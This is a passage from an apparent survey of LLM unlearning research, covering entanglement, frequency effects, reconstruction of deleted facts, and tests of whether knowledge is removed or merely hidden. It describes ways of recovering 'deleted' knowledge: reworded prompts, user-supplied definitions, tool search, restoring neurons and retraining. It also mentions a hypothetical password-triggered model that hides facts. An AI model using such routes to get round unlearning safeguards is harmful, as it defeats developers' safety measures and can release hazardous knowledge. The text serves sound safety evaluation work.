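Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether this makes a difference. They fine-tuned three open models, with two to eight billion weights, on 862 facts about 100 invented people. One version of the training text stated each fact in its own sentences. Another combined all the facts about a person into a short biography, such as one of Richard Perry, an airline pilot from Maryland with a wife and four children. The researchers then tried to make the models unlearn 100 randomly chosen facts and keep the others.

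Wu and colleagues scored each result for selectivity. A score of 0.5 means that the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate, and higher scores mean that the unlearning is more selective. Gradient ascent scored between 0.55 and 0.65 when each fact had several sentences of its own, but between 0.45 and 0.54 when the facts came in biographies. In the runs that scored below 0.5, the model lost the facts it should have kept slightly faster than the ones it should have forgotten.

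Two more experiments suggest that the mixing was responsible. In one, the researchers targeted all 102 facts about 12 people, so that no biography contained both wanted and unwanted facts. The scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13. In the other, they kept the original random targets but wrote each biography as separate sentences, one per fact. The scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14, even though wanted and unwanted facts still appeared in the same passage. The problem apparently arises when the facts are interwoven in the same sentences.

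The models had learned these facts during fine-tuning, shortly before unlearning them. Wu and colleagues did not have the resources to test whether facts from the initial training behave in the same way. If they do, dangerous knowledge would be hard to delete without damaging the useful knowledge that appears alongside it. A research paper on a pathogen usually explains how the virus infects cells and how a vaccine might stop it in the same paragraphs, and no developer is likely to rewrite the scientific literature with one fact per sentence. Entanglement would also depend partly on how people happened to write about a subject, so the same fact could be easy or hard to delete.

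### Common facts and rare facts

Repetition is a more serious complication for the contrast between facts and concepts. In the experiment that Ai2 describes, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach found that more frequent facts were harder to erase from an Olmo model. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), they also trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million weights, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others.

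The researchers used gradient ascent to make the models unlearn answers to questions about people, such as where someone worked. In the smallest model, correct answers fell below 20 percent both for people mentioned often and for people mentioned rarely. But when the model was given the start of a biography to continue, it still named the correct employer about 20 percentage points more often for people mentioned often. Models of every size showed this gap. Larger models were also better at completing the biographies of people they could no longer answer questions about, so the usual test of asking questions became more misleading as models grew.

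Krishnan and colleagues could count how often a country appeared near its capital, or a book near its author, in the training data of the seven-billion-weight Olmo model. Pairs in the frequent group appeared at least 100 times as often as those in the infrequent group. When unlearning caused the same loss of general ability, the model forgot less of the frequent group. Even when it stopped giving the answers to questions about frequent pairs, it could still classify proposed answers as true or false almost perfectly.

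*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, July 2026) seems to reach the same conclusion, but its numbers are less clear than that conclusion. The researchers sorted 11,600 questions by how many people visit the Wikipedia page on each question's subject. They fine-tuned Llama models on all the questions, then made them unlearn either the least popular or the most popular tenth. The table shows scores for the model with eight billion weights, which measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer.

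| Method and target | Targeted facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, rare | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent, popular | 1.00 → 0.19 | 0.99 → 0.41 |
| NPO, rare | 0.97 → 0.76 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| NPO, popular | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.99 → 0.83 |
| RMU, rare | 0.97 → 0.73 | 0.99 → 0.62 |
| RMU, popular | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. The damage is certainly greater, but some of the difference may come from extra forgetting. They used the same settings for both groups, and with gradient ascent and NPO these settings made the model forget far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones. The ratio of the loss of facts meant to be retained to the loss of targeted facts was about twice as high for popular facts as for rare ones under gradient ascent and RMU,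 but about the same under NPO.

The two groups also differ in where the knowledge came from. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.54 on the popular facts and only 0.05 on the rare ones, measured on a slightly larger selection of facts. It had therefore only just learned most of the rare facts, and recent knowledge may be easier to remove for reasons unrelated to popularity. Results from a second model, Gemma 7B, fit the conclusion better. With gradient ascent, its score on rare facts fell from 0.46 to 0.25, while its score on popular facts fell only from 0.91 to 0.85.

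The experiment also shows how easily standard tests miss collateral damage. When gradient ascent deleted the popular facts, the Llama model lost more than half of its score on facts it was supposed to keep, yet its MMLU score fell only from 67.0 to 65.9 percent. The researchers' examples of failure include a model that answers "LaBaguette" when asked for the capital of France. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also cites evidence that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can overlook this kind of harm, and recommends checking a forget set for likely damage before unlearning begins.

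Wu and colleagues found that models forgot more selectively when the training data stated each fact in several ways. Paraphrasing improved or matched the result in 44 of 48 comparisons. This does not necessarily mean that repetition makes a fact easier to delete, because the experiment paraphrased every fact, including the ones the model had to keep. In the frequency studies, by contrast, the target was more common than the knowledge around it.

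There are two possible explanations for the effect of frequency. A model may learn a common fact more firmly, so removing it takes more training steps, each of which further damages other knowledge. Or a common fact may be more entangled with other knowledge because it appears in so many contexts. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France comes up in texts about politics, tourism, history and food, and a model may use it to make sense of all of them. In that case, the fact would behave much like a concept, even though it can be stated in one sentence. The evidence does not yet distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

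Whether something is a fact or a concept doesn't fully determine how hard it is to unlearn. This could be mildly encouraging for biosecurity, since the most dangerous details about pathogens are presumably rare in the training data. It is less encouraging for skills, which depend on common knowledge as well as rare details.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares broad and narrow targets by arranging knowledge in levels, from what the DNA double helix is down to the year of its discovery. It reports that changes to broad concepts hit a lower ceiling than changes to specific facts, as the entanglement argument predicts. But the accuracies plotted for the three levels all lie between about 20 and 24 percent on four-option questions, which is no better than guessing, so the small differences between them are weak evidence about either concepts or facts.

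### Protecting the harmless neighbours

One natural response to entanglement is to find the directions that harmless knowledge uses and prevent unlearning from changing them. Wang and colleagues' editing method does this with general retained text. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) applies the idea to the hardest cases, harmless questions that closely resemble dangerous ones. It is the most direct response to the claim that nobody can separate dual-use concepts.

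The method starts from a collection of 2,595 paired questions. Each pair contains a hazardous request and a harmless one from the same field, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking that a repair has worked. Ronchetti runs harmless questions through the model and records the activations h that enter a chosen layer. A standard calculation then finds the main directions in which these activations lie, enough of them to account for 95 percent of the activations' total squared size. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the method forms

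P = I − VVᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying by P deletes whatever part of an activation lies in the protected directions. If unlearning would change the layer's weights by ΔW, the method changes them by ΔW·P instead. For any activation h that lies entirely in the protected directions, Ph = 0, so the layer's output stays exactly the same.

Protecting the harmless questions might leave no room for unlearning, as with Wang and colleagues' edits. Ronchetti found plenty of room in four open models with three or four billion weights. The protected directions took up an average of only 8 percent of the total in the layers the method changes. But protecting more questions increases that share. In another part of the same models, it grew from 4 percent with 10 questions to 27 percent with 500, and to 59 percent when the protection had to cover 99 percent of the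 activity. Users of a public chatbot ask a much greater variety of harmless questions than these tests covered.

The main version of the method applies gradient ascent to texts on offensive computer security, within the permitted directions. On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut the share of hazardous requests that the model answered from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, and the model still answered all the harmless ones. On Gemma 3 4B, the share of hazardous requests answered fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. At first sight, the method seems to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge, which Barez and colleagues doubted was possible.

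However, the test measures whether the model answers or refuses, not whether its answers are right. A model that gave wrong advice on every harmless question would still get a perfect score. On the WMDP computer security questions, which do measure knowledge, Qwen's score fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. Ronchetti accepts that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the underlying facts. SmolLM3's results support this reading. That model rarely refused to begin with, answering about 99 percent of the hazardous requests before unlearning, and it answered slightly more afterwards.

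Where the method did reduce knowledge, it reduced other knowledge as well. On Granite 4.2 3B, the WMDP score fell from 38.4 to 28.1 percent, but MMLU fell from 52.4 to 32.3. A second version of the method, which edits the weights in one calculation without further training, shows the exchange more gradually. These are its results on Gemma, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Share of harmless activity protected | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
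|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| 90 percent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| 95 percent | 39.1 | 54.6 |
| 99 percent | 40.1 | 56.5 |

We would expect this pattern from the invented example with a cosine of 0.8. As the method protects more directions, the model keeps more of its general knowledge, but also more of its dangerous knowledge.

The protection may not have caused the good results on Qwen. Ronchetti also ran the same gradient ascent without any protected directions, and reports that this version was no less willing to answer harmless questions. When hazardous requests came alone, the protected version answered 1.5 percent of them and the unprotected version 4.2 percent. When one harmless question and its answer came first, the protected version answered 15.8 percent of the hazardous requests and the unprotected version none. Ronchetti suggests that training without protection had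 damaged the model's ability to process the harmless example. That is plausible, but testing whether the unprotected version still answered harmless questions correctly would have settled the matter.

The protected model also showed no recovery on WMDP during 100 steps of further training on computer security texts, but its score had fallen by only about one percentage point, so there was little to recover. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or NPO, or try it on larger models. The method may be a good way to make a closed model refuse dangerous requests without refusing similar harmless ones, but it offers little protection for an open-weight model.

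## How a model can rebuild what was deleted

Even if a developer overcame entanglement and could delete any item from a language model without harming its other knowledge, the model might still be able to infer the item from what remains. Similarly, someone who forgets a friend's age but remembers her year of birth can work out the age to within a year.

### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

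1. A useful model generalises, so it can produce correct statements that its training data does not contain.
2. An item that a developer deletes often follows from items that remain.
3. Therefore, deleting the item does not by itself stop the model from producing it.

Useful models generalise, because a model that could only repeat its training text could not answer a new question or write a new program. Whether a deleted item follows from the remaining information depends on the item. Latent information, which no document states, follows from other information by definition. Many facts that documents do state also follow from other information.

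However, even if a deleted item follows from what a model retains, the model may not be able to infer it. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which opening move is best, but a beginner who knows the rules doesn't know the move.

If the model can infer a deleted fact from what it still knows, the developer's options are poor. Suppose A and B together imply C, and the developer wants to remove C. Deleting A or B as well means losing something the developer may have wanted to keep. Weakening the model's general ability to draw inferences would make it useless for most work. The developer could also try to train the model to reason normally except when combining A and B. But neural networks tend to learn simple, general patterns, so such a narrow exception would probably either fail when someone rewords the question or spread to other inferences.

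### A family example

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ann is Cal's mother. The model also knows three pairs of facts:

- Dan is Cal's father, and Ann is Dan's wife.
- Eve is Cal's sister, and Ann is Eve's mother.
- Gus is Cal's son, and Ann is Gus's grandmother on his father's side.

If we ignore stepmothers and half-sisters, each of the three pairs implies that Ann is Cal's mother, so the developer has to delete at least one fact from each. No fact appears in more than one pair, so that takes at least three more deletions. In general, if m sets of facts each imply the target and no two sets overlap, the developer needs at least m further deletions.

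Three is only a minimum. Suppose the developer breaks the first pair by deleting "Dan is Cal's father", but the model still contains the facts that Dan is Eve's father and Eve is Cal's sister. The model can use these to recover the deleted fact, then combine it with Ann's marriage to Dan to recover the target. Deleting the marriage would have been better. Overlap between routes can also help the developer. If every route to the target went through Ann's marriage to Dan, deleting that one fact would be enough.

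A model can infer a concept in far more ways than a fact, though many of the clues are only suggestive. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must forget who runs a company. It may still retain the facts that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they leave little doubt. Everyday associations, such as what an object is used for, are looser still. Dahal and colleagues included some in their benchmark and note that they often have several valid answers.

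A developer is therefore unlikely to find every route. Suppose any one route is enough to rebuild the concept, and the developer has a 95 percent chance of finding and breaking each route, independently of the others. With three routes, the chance of breaking them all is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. With a hundred, it is about 0.6 percent. A concept like gravity, which thousands of ordinary texts support, has many more routes than that.

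### Experiments on implied facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing family relationships, such as that a man's child is also his wife's child. A model has "deeply" unlearned a fact if the fact can no longer be deduced with these rules from what the model still knows. For some facts, this required deleting more than ten others.

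The researchers tried to delete 55 family facts, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a method first used to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. They measured recall, the share of the necessary deletions a method made, and accuracy, the share of all other facts the model kept. There are usually several minimal sets of deletions that would each be enough, so they scored each method against the set it came closest to completing.

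Gradient ascent could delete the target fact alone without much damage, but no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best average accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which means the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts in the attempt to delete one. Even a recall of 0.8 may leave a way to rebuild the deleted fact, since one intact pair of facts is enough. Family facts were damaged more than biographical ones, as one would expect from entanglement. Slightly more encouragingly, the three best methods worked better on the two larger models.

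Real facts are messier than facts about invented families. Wei and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each unlearn 200 facts from a database built largely on Wikipedia. They then questioned each model about related facts, up to three links away from the target, and gave its confident answers to a separate AI judge. The judge rated from 0 to 5 how surely it could infer the target from those answers alone. One target was that an architecture firm had created an office complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was unsure of this, but it still linked the firm to a property company and the property company to the complex. From those links, the judge inferred that the firm had created the complex.

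In most cases, the measured success of unlearning fell by at least 20 percent once the judge could use related facts. For one version of NPO on Qwen, it fell from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the judge can no longer infer anything. Some of the larger percentage falls mean little, because the methods had barely worked to begin with. In one case, the score fell by 74 percent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007.

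When a model in the experiment kept most of its knowledge about things near the target, it also kept most of the facts that supported the target. The usual remedy for collateral damage, a retain set that protects a fact's neighbours, can therefore also protect the facts a model could use to rebuild the deleted one.

Both studies measured whether someone could infer the deleted fact from what the model still knew. Wu and colleagues applied their rules to the surviving facts, and Wei and colleagues had a judge make the inference. Neither study tested whether the unlearned model would make the inference itself.

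### Thirteen methods on one benchmark

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests whether forgetting carries over to other ways of asking by questioning unlearned models directly. Its benchmark, UGBench, covers 13 versions of existing unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and instructing the model to act as if it had forgotten. For example, one method made a model give the wrong genre for a fictitious author, but the model gave the right one when the researchers reworded the question.

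They also tested questions that are logically related to the target. If a model has unlearned that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, it should not be able to use that fact to answer the questions below. The scores are for a model with 1.3 billion weights and measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, up to 100.

| Type of question | After unlearning, across 13 methods | Model not fine-tuned on the facts |
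|---|---|---|
| Reversed: who is Prince William's father? | 82 to 97 | 50 |
| Another name: who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | 65 to 97 | 50 |
| One step further: when is Prince Charles's son's birthday? | 82 to 99 | 49 |

These are very poor results for unlearning. Wang and colleagues also found that the correct answer often became likely again in the middle layers of unlearned models. Their own method trains a model to imitate the confused predictions it makes when noise hides the important words, but the model still scored about 86 on the questions that go one step further.

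However, a correct answer about the birthday doesn't show that the model rebuilt the deleted fact. The question tests a consequence of the fact, not the premises that imply it. The model may never have lost the fact, or may have stored the answer separately. The benchmark is good evidence that forgetting generalises badly, but only indirect evidence that models can rebuild deleted facts.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes a benchmark based more closely on rules of logic. One rule covers substitution, because a model may retain a fact under an alias or an equivalent description after losing the usual wording.

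### Models that never saw the deleted material

The image generator CommonCanvas can draw something like Mickey Mouse without having trained on unlicensed pictures of him, but personal photographs in its training data did show him. It therefore doesn't prove that a model can rebuild something absent from its training data. Producing new pictures of him required some generalisation, but the training data already included his distinctive features, such as his ears. A stronger demonstration would use a model trained on images of mice, gloves and cartoons, but none that showed this character in any form.

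The case also undermines a possible legal defense. Suppose an artist sues a company because its model produces pictures very like hers, and the company retrains the model without her work but still gets similar pictures. Bogen and colleagues argue that this wouldn't prove her work wasn't the cause, because photographs, copies and imitations of it may still be in the training data.

The evidence from text is similar. When Liu and colleagues deleted partial matches as well as exact copies from the training data and retrained their models, the models could complete hardly any of the deleted passages. Little of the apparent rebuilding had therefore come from inference.

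In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues built training sets that avoided any long overlap with a chosen text, for example by cutting it into short overlapping pieces. Models fine-tuned on these sets could still reproduce the text word for word. This shows that a developer can search the data for a forbidden passage, find nothing, and still train a model that reproduces it. It doesn't show that a model can discover the text unaided, because whoever builds such a set must already have the text.

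### Ununlearning

A user can also help the model rebuild what it lost. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning": the prompt reintroduces knowledge that a developer removed, or that the model never learned. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task or idea from the text in front of it. Let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the questions it should no longer answer. Ununlearning succeeds when

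M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

so that the unlearned model with the right prompt answers about as well as the original did without it.

Their example uses six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly deletes the concept of a tiger. A user can write "call a big, striped cat a tiger", and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete stripes or size, but then the model could no longer recognise a zebra.

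Better unlearning would not help, because even a model retrained without any mention of tigers would understand the user's definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They accept that filters have limits too, partly because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

Their paper is an argument and reports no experiments. How much the argument matters depends on how much the user has to supply. Defining a tiger takes only a few words, and the user then gets everything the model can infer about big cats. If the missing knowledge fills a textbook, the user has to find the textbook and supply its contents. The worrying cases are those in which a short, easily available hint lets the model produce a long answer that the user could not have written.

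### Search tools and long reasoning

Many AI systems in 2026 can look up the missing text themselves, so the user no longer has to supply it. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues used NPO to make models unlearn facts about public figures and the contents of books, then connected the models to tools such as web search. The scores measure how much of the unwanted content the models produced.

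| | Public figures | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, without tools | 57.7 | 37.9 |
| After unlearning, without tools | 44.6 | 9.7 |
| After unlearning, with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 |

For public figures, the unlearned model with tools revealed more than the original had without them. Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to discourage it from looking up the targets, rewarding uninformative answers and penalising any search for a target, even one that found nothing. This lowered the score for public figures with tools to 47.5, but it also lowered the score on related facts the model was meant to keep, from 60.6 to 55.8. The training makes the model avoid the search, so it presumably does less against a user who runs the search and pastes in the results.

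A system with a long-term memory may also recover a deleted fact from its stored records. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that a fact from an old conversation may survive in a summary, a user profile or a search index after someone deletes the original record. Their experiments don't measure how often this restores a deleted fact, because the memory and search collections they used contained nothing about the authors the model was meant to forget.

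A web search finds only what somebody has published, so a user who wants a single public fact could find it without the model. Search makes more difference when a model can find dozens of scattered documents, understand them and combine them into an answer that none of them contains.

Long reasoning could do something similar with knowledge still in the weights. A model that cannot connect two facts in one step may succeed if it first writes "Dan is Cal's father", then "Ann is Dan's wife", and then draws the conclusion. A model that can manage more steps can rebuild a target from more distant facts.

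There is little direct evidence for this. Wang and colleagues ran part of UGBench on an eight-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. After unlearning with seven existing methods, it scored 57 to 63 on direct questions about the deleted facts, and 72 to 76 on questions that go one step further. The gap was somewhat smaller than for Llama 2 7B, which the researchers take as a sign that reasoning models forget implied facts better. But the reasoning model also lost about a quarter more of its usefulness, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been damage to the model. It was also a small model from early 2025. Leading models now reason far better, so they may also be better at rebuilding deleted facts.

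### When rebuilding fails

Models don't make every inference they could. *Behemoth* (2026) describes an experiment with invented facts of the form "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". If the model had learned to infer people's towns from their employers, it would have needed hardly any extra room for the towns. But adding the towns reduced the number of people it could store accurately by a third, to about 80,000, which suggests that it had largely memorised the towns separately. If a developer deleted only the statement that Mary lives in Springfield, a model like this might no longer be able to say where she lives, at least until someone asked it to reason step by step.

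Long derivations are also fragile. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, a ten-step derivation succeeds about 35 percent of the time. The user may not be able to tell a correct result from a plausible wrong one. But this protection weakens quickly as models improve. At 99 percent per step, the same derivation succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

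Arbitrary knowledge is harder to rebuild. No amount of reasoning will reveal Susan's phone number, because nothing about her determines it. Someone who knows the area code still faces ten million combinations of the other seven digits. If every record of the number is gone from the weights, and no tool or prompt supplies it, a smarter model is no better at guessing it. Much scientific knowledge is partly like this. Researchers learn by trial and error which conditions make an experiment work, and theory may narrow the possibilities without settling the answer. Roger's hope that a model would find virology hard to rediscover depends on virology containing a lot of this trial-and-error knowledge. The same hope is much less plausible for mathematics or programming, where a model can often check its own attempts.

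Deletion can still be useful even if a model can rebuild what was deleted. The law already accepts obstacles that a determined person can overcome. Bogen and colleagues recount a 2019 case about requests to remove links from Google's search results. The EU's highest court accepted measures that would at least "seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links, and did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data.

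That standard suits privacy better than weapons. Susan is much better off if most curious strangers give up before they find her number. With a weapon, one person who persists may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the obstacle has to stop the most capable people likely to try. Deletion could still stop a beginner who doesn't know which definition to supply or whether the model's reasoning is sound, but a specialist would be much harder to stop because they could supply the missing pieces and correct the model's mistakes.

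## Gone or only hidden: testing whether a capability was removed

A model may also produce "deleted" knowledge simply because the knowledge was never removed. Knowledge is absent from a model if the weights hold no information about it beyond what follows from everything else the model knows. It is hidden if the weights still encode it but the model doesn't produce it under ordinary conditions.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define absence exactly. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer (1948), θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is absent if

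I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and every training text had said so, the weights after unlearning would be no different, except by chance. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Testers have to judge whether knowledge is gone from what the model does. A failure to answer correctly is weak evidence that it is gone, because a model with hidden knowledge can fail too. If a model that knows nothing about a subject and a model that hides its knowledge would both score 25 percent on a four-option test, that score doesn't help tell them apart. The model may also have refused, misread the format or stopped working properly. A correct answer is much stronger evidence that the knowledge remains, if the model couldn't have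 guessed it. Anyone who wants to show that knowledge is gone should therefore try as hard as possible to get correct answers from the model.

### Low scores on multiple-choice questions

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to recognise the right answer, connect it with a letter and output that letter. Unlearning may disrupt only the last two steps.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the WMDP computer security questions to test publicly available models that had unlearned the subject. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on this research from Anthropic's fellowship program, they scored 23 models in two ways. In the first, the usual format, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some models scored close to 25 percent. In the second, they removed the letters and compared the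 probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

The press report describes two ways knowledge was hidden in the models. In some models, text about computer security sets off a disturbance that scrambles the later calculation. The methods that look most successful on the usual test produce models of this kind. In others, including those put through gradient ascent or NPO, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the layers near the output then suppress it. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original state made some of the right answers rank first again. With two other methods, the right answer ranked first on 32 to 47 percent of questions, and undoing a single shift in the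 activations raised this to between 72 and 84 percent.

The ranking test could overstate a model's knowledge of computer security. Test writers often word the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones, so a model may be able to pick it by its wording without knowing the subject. Testing a similar model that had never learned computer security would show how much the wording helps. But whatever the models had used to pick the right answers was evidently still in their weights. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

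Two other studies of models' internals reach similar conclusions. *Erase or Hide?* finds that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that suppress the target knowledge without erasing it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) finds that the internal features of many unlearned models still distinguish the "forgotten" data well. These models fail on that data mainly because their last-layer features no longer match the classifier that turns them into an answer.

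This can be true even though Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers could barely read the right answers from the activations of an RMU model. Deeb and Roger explain that such classifiers can find only information that reaches the activations. Information can remain in the weights without appearing there. Other researchers got hazardous answers out of RMU models by rewording their requests.

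The language of the question also matters, because forgetting may not carry over to distant languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning in one language may also affect a second language more than unlearning in the second affects the first.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Testers can't try every wording, language and trick. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem by training the model to answer. It has five steps:

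1. Collect facts that are independent of each other, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Make the model unlearn both groups.
4. Retrain it on T only.
5. Test it on V.

If unlearning has given the model a general tendency to suppress facts of this kind, retraining on T should reverse that tendency for V too. But retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, because the two groups of facts are independent. If the model can then answer questions about V, the answers must have still been in its weights after unlearning.

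They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts it had learned during its initial training. The first was the years of major twentieth-century events. The second used MMLU questions, sorted into groups of subjects that had little to do with each other. The third was a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped or required skill. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth.

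The researchers tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For the main results, they used only settings that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5 percent. They trained the models to unlearn using plain sentences and tested them with multiple-choice questions, so a model that had merely become bad at one format would not pass as having unlearned.

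They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was above 88 percent for all three methods and all three sets of facts. The test groups were fairly small, so each accuracy could be off by about 5 percentage points, but that is much too little to change the conclusion. Even when Deeb and Roger used RMU on the historical dates so aggressively that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25 percent, retraining brought most of the dates back. Protection by the retain loss therefore can't by itself explain why the facts survived.

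### What the recovery rate means

A recovery rate of 88 percent doesn't mean that 88 percent of the facts were still there, because the formula uses raw accuracy and a model can guess. Suppose that three models take the test, with these invented scores:

| Model | Accuracy on V before retraining | Accuracy on V after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 80 |
| Unlearned | 30 | 72 |
| Control, which never saw the facts | 25 | 30 |

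The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90 percent. But the control model, which has nothing to recover, gets 30/80, or about 38 percent. A fairer figure subtracts the control's score from both of the others:

(72 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 84 percent

The correction is small here, but it would matter much more for a method that worked. If the unlearned model had scored only 32 after retraining, its recovery rate would be 40 percent, which would suggest only partial removal. The corrected rate would be 2/50, or 4 percent, which would suggest almost complete removal. The correction would also lower Deeb and Roger's result somewhat. For instance, if the original model had scored 60 percent and guessing gave 25, a recovery rate of 88 percent would become about 79 percent.

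Researchers can also use a control model to check the assumption that the facts are independent. If retraining on T raises the V score of a model that never saw any of the facts, then T must contain clues to V. Deeb and Roger ran this check on a fourth set of facts, which paired invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birth years scored at most 31.2 percent on V after retraining on T. This is slightly above chance, perhaps because they reported the best score from many training settings. They could not run the check on the historical dates, since that would have required a language model that had never read about them.

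Tests often lack this control. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that some tests add a lot of new information to the model and may therefore teach it the knowledge they are supposed to detect. It also finds that results vary greatly between tasks, so failure on one task does not reliably predict the result on another.

Retraining can also raise a model's score on the target by repairing general damage, which testers could mistake for the return of a hidden capability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that collapsed during unlearning and was partly repaired by further training. Its score on the target rose because it was working better in general. Conversely, three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had badly damaged regained at most 1.2 percentage points, which could look like successful removal to someone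 who saw only that number. Testers can guard against both mistakes by tracking the model's score on unrelated subjects. If it rises along with the score on the target, the model is probably recovering from general damage.

### Recently learned facts

Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning, then made it unlearn them. The results were very different from those for the other facts. RMU again did badly, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that knew none of them would have had a recovery rate only a little lower than that, so these two methods seem to have removed almost all of the knowledge.

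The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, which may also have been easier to unlearn because they were completely random. Still, the result is a strong reason for caution about TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about its fictitious authors. A method could pass TOFU but fail to remove knowledge about pathogens that the model learned from thousands of documents during its initial training.

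They also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. During unlearning, they also trained the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so that it had to hide specific birthdays rather than the whole topic. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83 percent.

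A model can still pass this test without having lost any of the facts. Deeb and Roger point out that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on T might leave V hidden. A developer could in theory build a model that reveals certain facts only when the prompt contains a secret password, and retraining without the password might never uncover them. So a high recovery rate is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low one is weaker evidence that it worked.

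### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

Retraining requires access to the weights. Users of a closed model can only change what they type, so the relevant test for them is how well the unlearning withstands clever prompts. In November 2026, the Microsoft Research blog post *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) described a gap between seeming to forget information and resisting its recovery. The full study behind the post, by the same researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, had appeared in August as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026).

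The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights on all the TOFU authors, then made it unlearn the answers to the 40 questions about two of them. They used NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO: SimNPO, which is simpler, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. A second language model then rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

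| Method | Similarity to a model that never saw the two authors | Successful attacks (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
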